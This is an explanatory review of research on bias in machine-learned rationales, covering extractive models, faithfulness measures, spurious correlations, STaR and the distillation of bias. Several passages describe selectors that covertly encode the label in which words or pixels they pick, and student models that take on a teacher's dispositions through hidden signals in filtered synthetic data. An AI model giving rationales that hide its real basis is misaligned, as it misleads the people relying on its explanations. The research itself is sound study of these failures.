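# Bias in machine-learned rationales and its effect on the people who read them

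## What is a machine-learned rationale, and when is it biased?

A machine-learned rationale is the evidence or reasons that a machine-learning model gives for an output. It may be a few highlighted words in a job application, a chart of the features that raised a borrower's risk score, or a written paragraph. Researchers developed rationales because it is hard to tell how a neural network arrives at a prediction, and because the people who act on those predictions, such as recruiters, doctors and loan officers, need a way to check them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) also cites a legal reason, the European Union's AI Act, which entitles people to a clear explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision about them.

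Rationales can carry the biases of the data or the model behind them, but a biased rationale doesn't necessarily change what the reader decides. A recruiter who rejects a woman after seeing one may only have followed the recommendation that came with it. To find out, researchers have to run an experiment that varies the rationale and the recommendation separately.

### The BIOS dataset

This research repeatedly uses a dataset of online biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues introduced in *Bias in Bios* (2019). They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name, followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. They inferred each person's gender, male or female, from pronouns, and acknowledge that this leaves out people who are neither. The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography without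 its first sentence, which states the occupation. The dataset contained 397,340 biographies, including 118,400 of professors (the most common occupation) and 1,406 of rappers (the least common). The median length was 72 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a version with 393,423 biographies, also with 28 occupations and binary gender labels.

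The task resembles what a recruiter does with a candidate's web page. It also suits the study of bias because most occupations in the data are dominated by one gender.

### Three forms of rationale

Suppose a model correctly predicts that the person in this invented biography is a nurse: "She has spent twelve years on surgical wards in Leeds. She teaches diabetes care and runs with a women's athletics club." The reader could see the model's rationale in any of three forms.

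| Form | What the reader might see | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive rationale | "surgical wards", "teaches diabetes care" | The model selects these words, then predicts "nurse" from them alone |
| Post-hoc highlight | The whole biography, with "wards" and "diabetes" in dark shading and "She" in light shading | A separate method scores every word after the prediction |
| Written rationale | "Long experience on wards and a teaching role in diabetes care point to nursing." | A language model composes the sentences |

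LIME and SHAP produce many of the post-hoc highlights in use. LIME varies the input many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP averages each feature's contribution to the prediction over all possible combinations of features.

A written rationale is not limited to the words of the input, which makes it more expressive and usually easier to read (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021, *Teach Me to Explain*). A language model's step-by-step reasoning is also a written rationale. Different forms of rationale can be combined, as when Van den Bulck and colleagues gave language models SHAP scores and had them write to rejected applicants. One model wrote to a loan applicant that the requested 48 months was far longer than the average of about 18 among approved applicants.

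Wiegreffe and Marasović, who reviewed 65 datasets of explanations, note that some researchers prefer the word "highlight" to "rationale" because "rationale" suggests a human-like intention.

### How a model selects and then predicts

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design that later extractive models follow, in which a selector and a predictor learn together. The design works as follows, in the notation of recent papers such as *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025).

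1. The selector reads the full text X, a sequence of tokens, and gives each token a probability of selection.
2. Sampling from these probabilities yields a mask M, a string of ones and zeros as long as the text.
3. The rationale is Z = M ⊙ X. The sign ⊙ means multiplication position by position, so a token with a one stays and a token with a zero goes blank.
4. The predictor receives Z and nothing else, and outputs the label.

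Training then minimises a cost with three terms:

cost = prediction error + λ₁ · (number of ones in M) + λ₂ · Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

Minimizing the prediction error trains the selector to keep words that are sufficient to predict the right answer. The λ₁ term penalizes every selected word, which keeps Z short. The λ₂ term penalizes every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. Selecting four adjacent words in the middle of a text adds a penalty of 4λ₁ + 2λ₂, while selecting four isolated words adds 4λ₁ + 8λ₂. A variant in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) replaces the per-word penalty with one that applies when the selected share of the text differs from a preset value.

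The selector learns only from whether the predictor gets the label right, without any labels showing which words are good reasons. A word that helps the prediction can therefore enter the rationale even if a person would not accept it as a reason, and in BIOS gendered words often help the prediction.

Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. If a reviewer gave appearance five stars, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The best version of their model selected 14% of the words as rationales for appearance, and 96.3% of these were in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. A comparison model based on attention, the weights that a neural network places on each word, reached 80.6%.

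### Faithful and plausible

That test measured plausibility, since it checked agreement with people. A rationale is plausible if it looks like a good reason to people, and faithful if it shows what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep the two properties apart, since either can occur without the other. They describe a judge who sees a predicted risk of reoffending with a convincing reason that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They argue that this may be the worst case, because the judge believes the reason is the model's own. Plausibility, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it, also does not depend on accuracy, so an explanation can be convincing even where the model is wrong.

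People cannot tell by looking whether a rationale is faithful, so the usual tests interfere with the input and watch the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, set out two such measures. Let p(X) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text, p(Z) the probability on the rationale alone, and p(X∖Z) the probability on the text without the rationale. Then:

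sufficiency = p(X) − p(Z)

comprehensiveness = p(X) − p(X∖Z)

Say the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.90 on the full biography, 0.85 on the selected words and 0.30 on what remains without them. Sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness 0.60. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness both speak for a faithful rationale. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.)

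In practice, a method can do better than another on one of the two properties and worse on the other. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked (0.42 against 0.28, where the maximum is 1). But the words LIME ranked highest mattered more to the model, with a comprehensiveness of 0.19 against 0.13.

Neither measure is fully reliable. Deleting words produces broken text unlike anything in the training data, and the model may be reacting to the breakage. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, therefore also used "soft" versions, which weaken each word in proportion to its score instead of deleting it. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found a different flaw. Their model for spotting personal attacks answered "no attack" when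 given an empty text, so an empty rationale for that answer counted as almost perfectly sufficient. They recommend correcting each score for the model's output on empty text.

Extractive rationales can be unfaithful even though the predictor receives only the selected words. DeYoung and colleagues treat them as faithful by construction, but Jacovi and Goldberg reply that any such claim needs checking. Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, explains that the selector processes the whole text, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by choosing words near the beginning for one label and near the end for the other. Holvoet tests for this by giving the same rationales to a separately trained predictor that hasn't learned the code. The drop in accuracy measures how unfaithful the selector and original predictor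 are.

### Three things called bias

Researchers call a rationale biased for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar complaint is that the rationale cites a sensitive attribute (a trait such as gender or race that should not affect the decision) or a proxy (a feature correlated with that trait). In the invented biography, "She" reveals gender directly, and the women's athletics club is a proxy for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for proxies in BIOS by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The remaining words that best predicted a person's gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". A network trained without the deleted words gave more attention to "women" in all occupations.

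A rationale may also mislead its reader by citing a spurious correlation that does not involve any social group. Such a correlation holds in the training data but is not a reason for the label. In the beer reviews, ratings of different aspects of the same beer correlate at 63.5% on average, because a drinker who likes the smell tends to like the taste. A selector for smell can therefore lower its prediction error by choosing praise of the taste.

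The remaining complaint is that rationales may be less accurate or harder to use for some groups than for others, whatever words they contain. Dhaini and colleagues compared six post-hoc methods on five language models, partly using pairs of sentences that differ only in their gendered words. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant gender difference in explanation quality, and 54.8% showed a sizeable one. The differences persisted in models trained from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs, which suggests that the explanation methods contribute to them. However, the task in those pairs was to identify the gender itself, which is very different from making a hiring or lending decision. On criminal records, where gender matters less to the prediction, the soft measures of faithfulness showed a difference in fewer than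 40% of runs.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that written rationales raise the same concern. Van den Bulck and colleagues asked five language models to explain to Saudi employees why a system had denied them promotion. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, correctly identified whether the most important feature helped or hurt the employee's chances for 70% of men but only 37% of women. They traced the gap to how it treated one to five years of work experience, which counted in the employee's favour but which it presented as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. Of the women, 53% had that much experience, compared with 26% of the men. The two most faithful models showed no such gaps in accuracy between groups.

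### Measuring whether decisions are fair

All three complaints are about rationales. Whether the decisions are fair is a separate question, and answering it requires counts over many people. Two measures of fairness are common.

Demographic parity means that all groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a post, and a model recommends 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, and parity would be a ratio of 1.

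Error-rate disparity is the difference between groups in how often the model makes a given kind of mistake. Suppose 60 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified, and the model recommends 45 of these men and 36 of these women. It fails to recommend 25% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, a disparity of 15 percentage points.

The measures can give conflicting results. If 60 men and 30 women were qualified, a model that made no mistakes would have no error-rate disparity but a parity ratio of 0.5.

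Research on BIOS mostly concerns classifiers' errors. One of De-Arteaga and colleagues' models recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the model recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool with a smaller share of women than the profession itself. Such figures need a large sample. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, found the standard fairness measures inconsistent on BIOS, especially with small training sets.

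### What a gendered word proves

The presence or absence of gendered words in a rationale doesn't establish whether the model is fair, so the counting is still necessary.

A rationale may cite a word that played no part in the decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues had language models explain predictions that students would fail, and stated in the prompt that the predicting system had not used the students' health. GPT-4o-mini still mentioned health for 27.9% of the students in poorer health, compared with 1.8% of the others, and nearly half of its mentions described health as affecting the outcome. These rationales were biased and false, but they are not evidence of bias in the system that made the predictions.

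A model may use a gendered word and still have equal error rates for men and women. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their network gave weight to "women" in occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well. Some gendered words also carry information that the task needs. He and colleagues give the example of a congressman who is good at singing, whom a classifier may well label a "singer" if it cannot see "congressman" or the pronouns. They argue that a model may fairly use only as much gendered information as the task requires. By that standard, a model should not rely on "professor", which often predicts gender in their data, when "NYU" and "teaches" are enough. Not everyone will accept this standard, since it allows some use of gender wherever gender helps.

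A rationale that cites no explicit gender words doesn't prove much about whether a model is biased either. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and titles from biographies, so no rationale could have cited them. The gaps between men and women shrank but did not close. In the neural network, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the model's advantage in recognising women fell only from 0.82 to 0.74. A second network still identified the person's gender in 68.2% of the stripped biographies, compared with 50% by guessing. So many ordinary words correlate slightly with gender that deleting all of them would not be feasible.

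## How does bias get into a rationale?

Rationales pick up bias because models are trained to produce rationales that lead to the right label, and biased reasons often do. An extractive model can learn a correlation from its training data, but its selector can also create a new one. Written rationales have a similar weakness, and a language model that learns to reason from another model's rationales may also learn that model's biases.

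### Any predictive word will do

The usual objective for an extractive model is to find the rationale Z that has the highest mutual information with the label Y. Mutual information measures how much the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the rationale, and H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are entropies, measured in bits. For two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 1 bit if the labels are equally likely and 0 if one of them is certain. Lei and colleagues pursue this objective by minimising the prediction error. The lowest possible error for a given rationale is H(Y|Z), so minimising the error maximises the mutual information.

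In an invented set of 100 biographies of professors and 100 of teachers, "he" occurs in 70 of the professors' biographies and 30 of the teachers', and the others use "she". "Research" occurs in 55 of the professors' biographies and 20 of the teachers'. In this example, the rationale can show only whether one of these words is present.

| Word | Professors | Teachers | Uncertainty left | Mutual information |
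|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | 70 | 30 | 0.881 bits | 0.119 bits |
| "research" | 55 | 20 | 0.903 bits | 0.097 bits |

The uncertainty about occupation starts at 1 bit, since the occupations are equally common. Of the 100 biographies with "he", 70% are of professors, which leaves 0.881 bits, and the 100 without it leave the same amount. Of the 75 with "research", 73% are of professors (0.837 bits), and of the 125 without it, 36% are (0.943 bits), for a weighted average of 0.903 bits. The pronoun leaves less uncertainty, so it becomes the one-word rationale, although "research" describes the job. This is partly because every biography has a pronoun, while 45 of the 100 professors' biographies don't contain "research".

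Allowing longer rationales doesn't necessarily remove the pronoun. If "he" and "research" occur independently of each other within each occupation, showing both yields about 0.201 bits of information, twice as much as "research" alone. The selector will keep the pronoun unless the penalty on length outweighs that gain.

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) generalizes the argument with a toy model of three yes/no features. One feature influences the label, another results from it, and the third has no direct link to the label but tends to follow the other two. If the label is a beer review's rating for smell, these features would be the description of the smell, the overall verdict and the description of the taste. Chang and colleagues chose the probabilities so that each feature predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, so mutual information gives no reason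 to prefer the real cause.

The researchers also tested this on film reviews. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of every sentence, choosing the mark so that it matched the review's label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other. In the test data, they reversed the link between punctuation and label. A standard model included the added punctuation in its rationales for 78.24% of test reviews, and the reversal held its accuracy to 72%. The researchers' own method never selected the punctuation and reached 87% accuracy.

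That method divides the data into "environments", such as different brands of beer. It trains one predictor that knows the environment and one that doesn't, and penalises the selector if knowing the environment helps. In the toy model, raising the frequency of the causal feature from 50% to 60% leaves its link to the label unchanged, but the feature that results from the label now predicts correctly 92.6% of the time when present and 86.7% when absent. The method uses this change to tell the two features apart. For the biographies, the environments might be countries or decades, but the method would only help if the link between pronoun and occupation differed between them. If men outnumbered women among professors to the same degree in every environment, "he" would be as stable a predictor as "research".

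Lei and colleagues' figure of 96.3% for appearance in beer reviews came from a model trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings of different aspects were less correlated. Chang and colleagues trained on the most correlated reviews instead, and limited rationales to ten words. Human annotators had marked only 13.5% of the words that the standard model selected for appearance, compared with 49.5% for Chang and colleagues' own method. The two models predicted the ratings about equally well (75.2% and 75.7%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

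*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) proposes a different objective, which judges a rationale by what the rest of the text loses without it. If the real reasons stay in the text, removing a spurious feature should matter no more than removing noise, so the objective doesn't reward the selector for choosing it. On six datasets, this improved agreement with human-marked rationales by up to 10.4% over recent methods based on mutual information.

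### When the selector creates the correlation

A rationale can be misleading even if the training data contain no spurious correlations. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) distinguishes correlations between features in the data from correlations that come from the mask, the selector's pattern of kept and blanked words. The usual remedies for correlations from the mask have little effect on correlations in the data.

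*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu et al.) explains how the mask can create a correlation. Imagine 100 positive and 100 negative beer reviews, all of which contain full stops and commas, so the presence of a full stop carries no information about the rating. Suppose the selector happens to select a full stop from 80 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones, and a comma from the rest. The predictor receives only what the selector selects, so a full stop in its input means an 80% chance of a positive review. The selected punctuation mark now carries 0.278 bits of information about the rating, more than twice as much as the pronoun in the biographies.

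Training can then strengthen the pattern. Once the predictor associates full stops with positive reviews, the selector can reduce the error further by showing full stops from positive reviews more consistently. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, a pattern T may be independent of the label in the data, so that P(Y|T) = P(Y), but become dependent on it once a selector g determines when T is shown. The choice of punctuation mark then works as a code for the label, which is the kind of code Holvoet tested for.

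In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a reviewer described a beer as "murky, semi-opaque honey", and the model correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance, but its entire rationale was a full stop. Liu and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

In principle, the same process could put gendered words into rationales even if men and women were equally common in every occupation. This would happen if the selector picked "she" from nurses' biographies and other words from surgeons' biographies. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because their data were beer reviews, hotel reviews and abstract graphs.

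### Selection bias or overfitting?

Liu and colleagues support their argument with an experiment on reviews of beer aroma. They trained a selector with only the penalties on length and scattered words, so it picked a more or less random tenth of each review. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor got only about 58% right when given the same snippets. They conclude that the snippets contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

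The experiment is better evidence of overfitting, in which a model memorises accidents of its training data, than of selection bias. The predictor trained on snippets did poorly on validation reviews, which were not in its training data. If the selector had consistently picked certain patterns from positive reviews, it would have done the same with the validation reviews, and the accuracy should have carried over. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the drop and attribute it to overfitting on simple patterns. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the snippets contained, since the full-text predictor was never trained on fragments.

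An earlier experiment on images gives stronger evidence that selection itself can carry the label. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, on pictures of handwritten digits. The selector showed the predictor only one pixel of each picture, yet the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits in unseen test pictures. One pixel can't show what a digit looks like, but the selector can recognise the digit and signal it through the position of the pixel it chooses.

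To confirm this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on randomly chosen pixels, so it couldn't learn the code. Given the pixels L2X had selected, the evaluator identified 11.4% of the digits, about as many as guessing would. Overfitting can't explain the 96.0%, because it was measured on new pictures. Jethani and colleagues also proved that such codes can be the best strategy under joint training. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and every selected feature adds to the penalty, the optimal selector picks at most one feature per input.

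The problem also occurred with chest X-rays. L2X detected enlarged hearts with 75.0% accuracy, but the evaluator reached only 54.0% from the same selected regions. Two radiologists then ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57. The researchers' own method, which trains the predictor on random selections so that it can't learn a code, averaged 1.08.

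Joint training can also lead the selector to leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. A heart scan may be the best guide when troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may be the best guide when it is normal. The selector can use the troponin result to choose the relevant image and then show only that image, so the reader could not tell that the blood test had influenced the prediction.

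### An attacker that finds empty patterns

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that adds a third network, the attacker. Training alternates between these steps:

1. The attacker reads a review and selects some of its words, with the goal of making the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that full stops mean "positive", the attacker only has to select a full stop from a negative review.
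2. The predictor trains on the attacker's selection with a target of 50% for each label. This teaches it that a full stop is not evidence either way.
3. The selector and the predictor also continue their normal training. Since full stops no longer reduce the error, the selector has to find something else.

Real reasons are harder for the attacker to exploit, because a negative review seldom contains much praise. But some do, and the remedy could then teach the predictor to disregard real praise. Liu and colleagues show that this shouldn't happen. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a given phrase and P₂ the share of negative ones. If the selector shows the phrase whenever it occurs in a positive review, and the attacker whenever it occurs in a negative one, the predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

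1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

This is at least 0.75 as long as the phrase is no more common in negative reviews than in positive ones.

Unfortunately, the formula also preserves the pronoun's influence. In the invented biographies, "he" has a P₁ of 0.7 for professors and a P₂ of 0.3 for teachers, so the predictor would still treat "he" as a sign of a professor, with 85% confidence. The remedy is meant for correlations that the selector creates, and Liu and colleagues tested it on a version of the beer reviews from which earlier researchers had removed correlations between aspects.

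The measure of success was F1, which combines the share of selected words that human annotators had marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. On beer reviews, the remedy raised the standard model's F1 in all nine settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. The largest gain, from 48.8 to 57.8, was for appearance with about a tenth of the text selected. The remedy also brought gains of up to 6.9 points when added to FR, a stronger model whose selector and predictor share part of their network. On hotel reviews, the standard model's F1 for service rose from 33.5 to 47.1.

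Liu and colleagues ran all the text experiments with a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The standard model improved in all twelve settings, so the overall result is unlikely to be luck, but the smaller gains could be. F1 measures agreement with people, so it tests plausibility.

They also report that the attacker usually misled the standard predictor, but that its success rate fell to about 50% with the remedy. The drop is less informative than it seems, because the remedy explicitly trains the predictor to be undecided about whatever the attacker selects.

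### Reasons written for a given answer

A language model can write a reason for almost any answer, including a biased one. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this ability into a training method, the "Self-Taught Reasoner". The researchers started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and about ten example questions with rationales. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for every question in a training set, and the researchers kept only the rationales that led to the correct answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for a rationale. They then removed this hint and fine-tuned the model on all the rationales it had produced for correct answers, as if it had reached every answer unaided.

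With this method, the model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60.0% when trained on answers alone. But the test's questions and answers contain biases, including gender bias. In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues warn that their method will amplify any bias that is "useful" for reaching the dataset's answers. They add that the hints make this worse, because biased answers that the model might not have given by itself are "pulled out of the model".

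Suppose a question asks who stayed home with a sick child, and the dataset's answer is "the mother". A model that first answered "the father" would be shown the supposedly correct answer and might write, "Mothers usually look after sick children." It would then train on this sentence as its own reasoning.

Like selector training, this method checks only the answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. In one case, the model wrote that Billy could be waiting for his wife at the airport, then gave the answer "train station", which was in the hint. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues say that questions with only two possible answers yield many poor rationales, and that filtering these out is an open problem. This matters for hiring and lending, where the decision is often yes or no.

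Zelikman and colleagues also report an encouraging sign: the model seemed to disregard gender where it was irrelevant. But they give only two examples. When asked where a woman should store her sunglasses, the model wrote that people store sunglasses in purses, and answered "purse". The rationale doesn't mention gender, but the answer may still depend on it. Zelikman and colleagues note that a model could choose answers in a biased way and write unbiased rationales for them.

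### Training on another model's rationales

Developers often train a small language model (the student) on the step-by-step reasoning of a larger one (the teacher), a form of distillation. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared models that had received several kinds of reasoning training with similar models that had not. They used about 3,460 prompts that invite stereotypes, sampled five answers to each, and had a language model judge them. The table gives the average share of answers that expressed a stereotype.

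| Instructions to the model | No reasoning training | Distilled from a reasoning teacher | Fine-tuned on reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.91% | 10.50% | 4.46% |
| Encourage bias without naming a group | 1.82% | 8.75% | 6.85% |

Distilled models stereotyped more often under both kinds of instructions. Fine-tuning on written reasoning had mixed effects. When the instructions encouraged bias against a particular group, the fine-tuned models stereotyped less often than the models without reasoning training (19.86% versus 26.55%).

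The comparison doesn't establish that the teachers' rationales passed on the bias. The largest increase was in models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for good answers instead of copying a teacher's reasoning. Kini and colleagues also scored only the final answers, so their figures don't measure bias in the rationales.

Reasoning training may instead weaken restraint that a model had learned earlier. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, distilled from one with 671 billion, showed levels of "criminal bias" similar to those of much smaller and less carefully trained models. Better reasoning doesn't seem to compensate for the lost restraint. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) compared a distilled version of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, with an ordinary version of the same size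 on BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering. The distilled version was more accurate but no less biased.

Using an unbiased teacher may not be enough either. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) used eight methods to reduce bias in teacher models, then distilled those models into students in the ordinary way. In many cases, the students relied more on spurious correlations than their teachers did. The improvements carried over best when teacher and student were similar in size.

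To isolate the teacher's influence, researchers have to change the teacher's disposition and keep the questions the same. Tang and Yen (2026) did this in *Imprinting*, although they studied willingness to risk harm to people, not a social bias. They trained one copy of a model to accept such risks and another to avoid them. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions step by step, and student models learned only from the correct answers, none of which dealt with safety. The students then had to choose between a business goal and avoiding harm in workplace scenarios. A student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose to avoid harm in 58.7% of cases, compared with 31.0% for the same kind of student taught by the harm-accepting teacher.

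The difference would be very hard to notice by reading the rationales. The two teachers would have continued the text differently at about 2% of positions, often with ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen excluded these positions from training, the gap between the two students shrank from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and from 23.5 to 9.5 for another type of student. The effect remained when a different model rewrote the answers. With teachers from a second model family, the effect was weaker and less consistent.

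*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) extends this kind of test to stereotypes about race, gender, religion and class. The training texts include stories and solutions to maths problems, and a filter removes every explicit reference to the target group. Any remaining signal lies in correlations across the whole dataset, so checking individual examples would miss it.

Student models may change how they explain their choices even if they never see a rationale. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), students trained on a teacher's numerical data from an unrelated visual task picked up the teacher's preferences for certain animals and faces. The training could also change the words they used to explain their image choices. But this transfer is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tested four models with the standard method, in which a prompt such as "You love owls"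 gives the teacher its preference, and found meaningful transfer in only one.

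## How much bias has been found in rationales?

Researchers have measured bias in rationales mainly by testing how much sensitive content they contain, or whether they are equally accurate or equally convincing for different groups. The largest effects come from models that are small and old by current standards. Newer language models produce fewer false statements, but the details they include can still depend on a person's race or health.

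### Gender in extractive rationales

He et al. trained an extractive model to predict occupations from BIOS biographies, then gave only its rationales to a separate classifier that predicts gender. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.98 in predicting gender, the same as on the full biographies. The rationales also gave the correct occupation 80% of the time, compared with 81% for the full text.

They repeated the test on toxicity detection, using 125,071 online comments that mention gender. The gender classifier's F1 was 0.55 on the rationales and 0.56 on the full comments. These scores are lower partly because the classifier had to distinguish four categories (female, male, transgender and other). Another gender model for the same comments had an F1 of 0.55 but was right 87% of the time, so it probably did badly only on the rarer categories.

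Some of the gendered words had little to do with toxicity. One comment mentioned attacks that kill babies in their mother's arms, and its rationale included "mother", which He and colleagues attribute to the many insults that contain the word. Another rationale included "lip", from the phrase "slip of the lip". The researchers note that "lip" often appears as part of "lipstick".

However, these scores don't show that the selectors favoured gendered words. He and colleagues set the selectors to keep about 70% of the words, and almost any selection of that length would reveal a person's gender. Suppose a biography contains four pronouns and a selector has a 70% chance of keeping each word, regardless of its meaning. The chance that it keeps at least one pronoun is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%. If it had only a 10% chance of keeping each word, that would fall to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. A more informative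 test would compare the rationales with random selections of the same length, but He and colleagues compared them only with the full text.

Their own results suggest that the length of the rationales affects how much bias is measured. In a version of the toxicity model trained to avoid gendered words, reducing the share of text selected from 70% to 30% lowered the gender F1 from 0.37 to 0.18. The shorter rationales also made toxicity detection much worse, lowering its F1 from 0.73 to 0.46.

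The result on BIOS supports a firmer conclusion, that nearly all of He and colleagues' rationales probably contained explicit gender words. Without names, pronouns and titles, De-Arteaga and colleagues' network identified only 68.2% of genders correctly. The two tests used different networks and measures, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. He and colleagues' classifiers were LSTMs, a type of network that transformers have largely replaced, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current models.

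### Irrelevant cues in court cases

Rationales can also rely on poor evidence without any visible demographic bias. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) studied about 11,000 cases of the European Court of Human Rights. The models read the facts of a case, selected about 30% of the paragraphs, and predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant accused a state of violating. When the researchers read the selected paragraphs, they found no demographic bias.

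The models had learned spurious correlations. They treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as support for claims under Article 3, which prohibits torture, and appeals to higher courts as support for claims under Article 5, on the right to liberty. In both cases they did so even when the facts offered no concrete evidence.

To measure the quality of the rationales, a legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases. For each case, the researchers took the same number of paragraphs from the top of the model's ranking. The expert had marked 53.6% of the paragraphs selected this way with the best model, compared with 35.1% of paragraphs selected at random. The expert noted that a subset of the relevant paragraphs can be enough to justify an allegation, so an incomplete rationale may still be good.

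The absence of visible demographic bias is weak evidence that the models were unbiased. A person reading rationales one at a time could easily miss a slight tendency to select different facts for applicants of different nationalities. The models also combined information across paragraphs before selecting any, so a selected paragraph could carry information from one the reader never sees, such as an opening paragraph that gives the applicant's year of birth and country of residence. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that demographic features may be "buried" in the models' internal representations.

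### Whose reasons do rationales match?

People disagree about what counts as a good reason, so a rationale may be more plausible to some groups than to others. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) analysed the judgements of 744 annotators in six groups. The annotators were Black, Latino or white, and either under 36 or over 37. Each annotator judged whether customer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for excerpts from film reviews, or answered common-sense questions, and then marked the words that supported their answers.

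Two people can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one question was where you would find people standing in a line outside, and "bus depot" was one of the answer choices. An annotator who chose it might mark "people standing", "a line outside" or both.

The researchers then compared the marked words with post-hoc highlights from 16 language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They used only the 522 items on which all six groups had given the same answer, so disagreement about the answer couldn't explain the results. They scored the overlap with F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.29. The difference between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054, which is small in absolute terms but nearly a fifth of the average score.

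On both kinds of reviews, the highlights generally matched older annotators better than younger annotators of the same ethnicity. The exception was on film reviews, where they matched younger white annotators better than older ones. On the common-sense questions, the groups hardly differed.

The models may not be the only source of these differences. White annotators' choices were the most similar to those of other groups, and young Black annotators' choices were among the least similar. A method that highlighted the words most people mark would therefore also match white annotators better. The scores also partly reflect individual habits, because only one person from each group marked each item and each group had 26 to 50 annotators per task.

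Jakobsen and colleagues found that larger models mostly agreed less with people, although they had expected the opposite. They tested two highlighting methods on three datasets. Agreement fell as model size increased in five of the six combinations, and the decline was statistically significant in four. In the sixth, agreement rose significantly. Larger models were still generally more accurate at the tasks. The researchers found no relationship between model size and the difference between groups.

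These results may not apply to current models, because the largest models in the study had only a few hundred million parameters. The study measured plausibility, so lower agreement could mean either that the larger models used different evidence or that the highlighting methods represented them less faithfully.

At least one of the patterns also appears in newer models. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), language models including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B listed the words behind their classifications. Their lists matched the words chosen by white annotators much better than those chosen by other groups. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not improve its match with that group.

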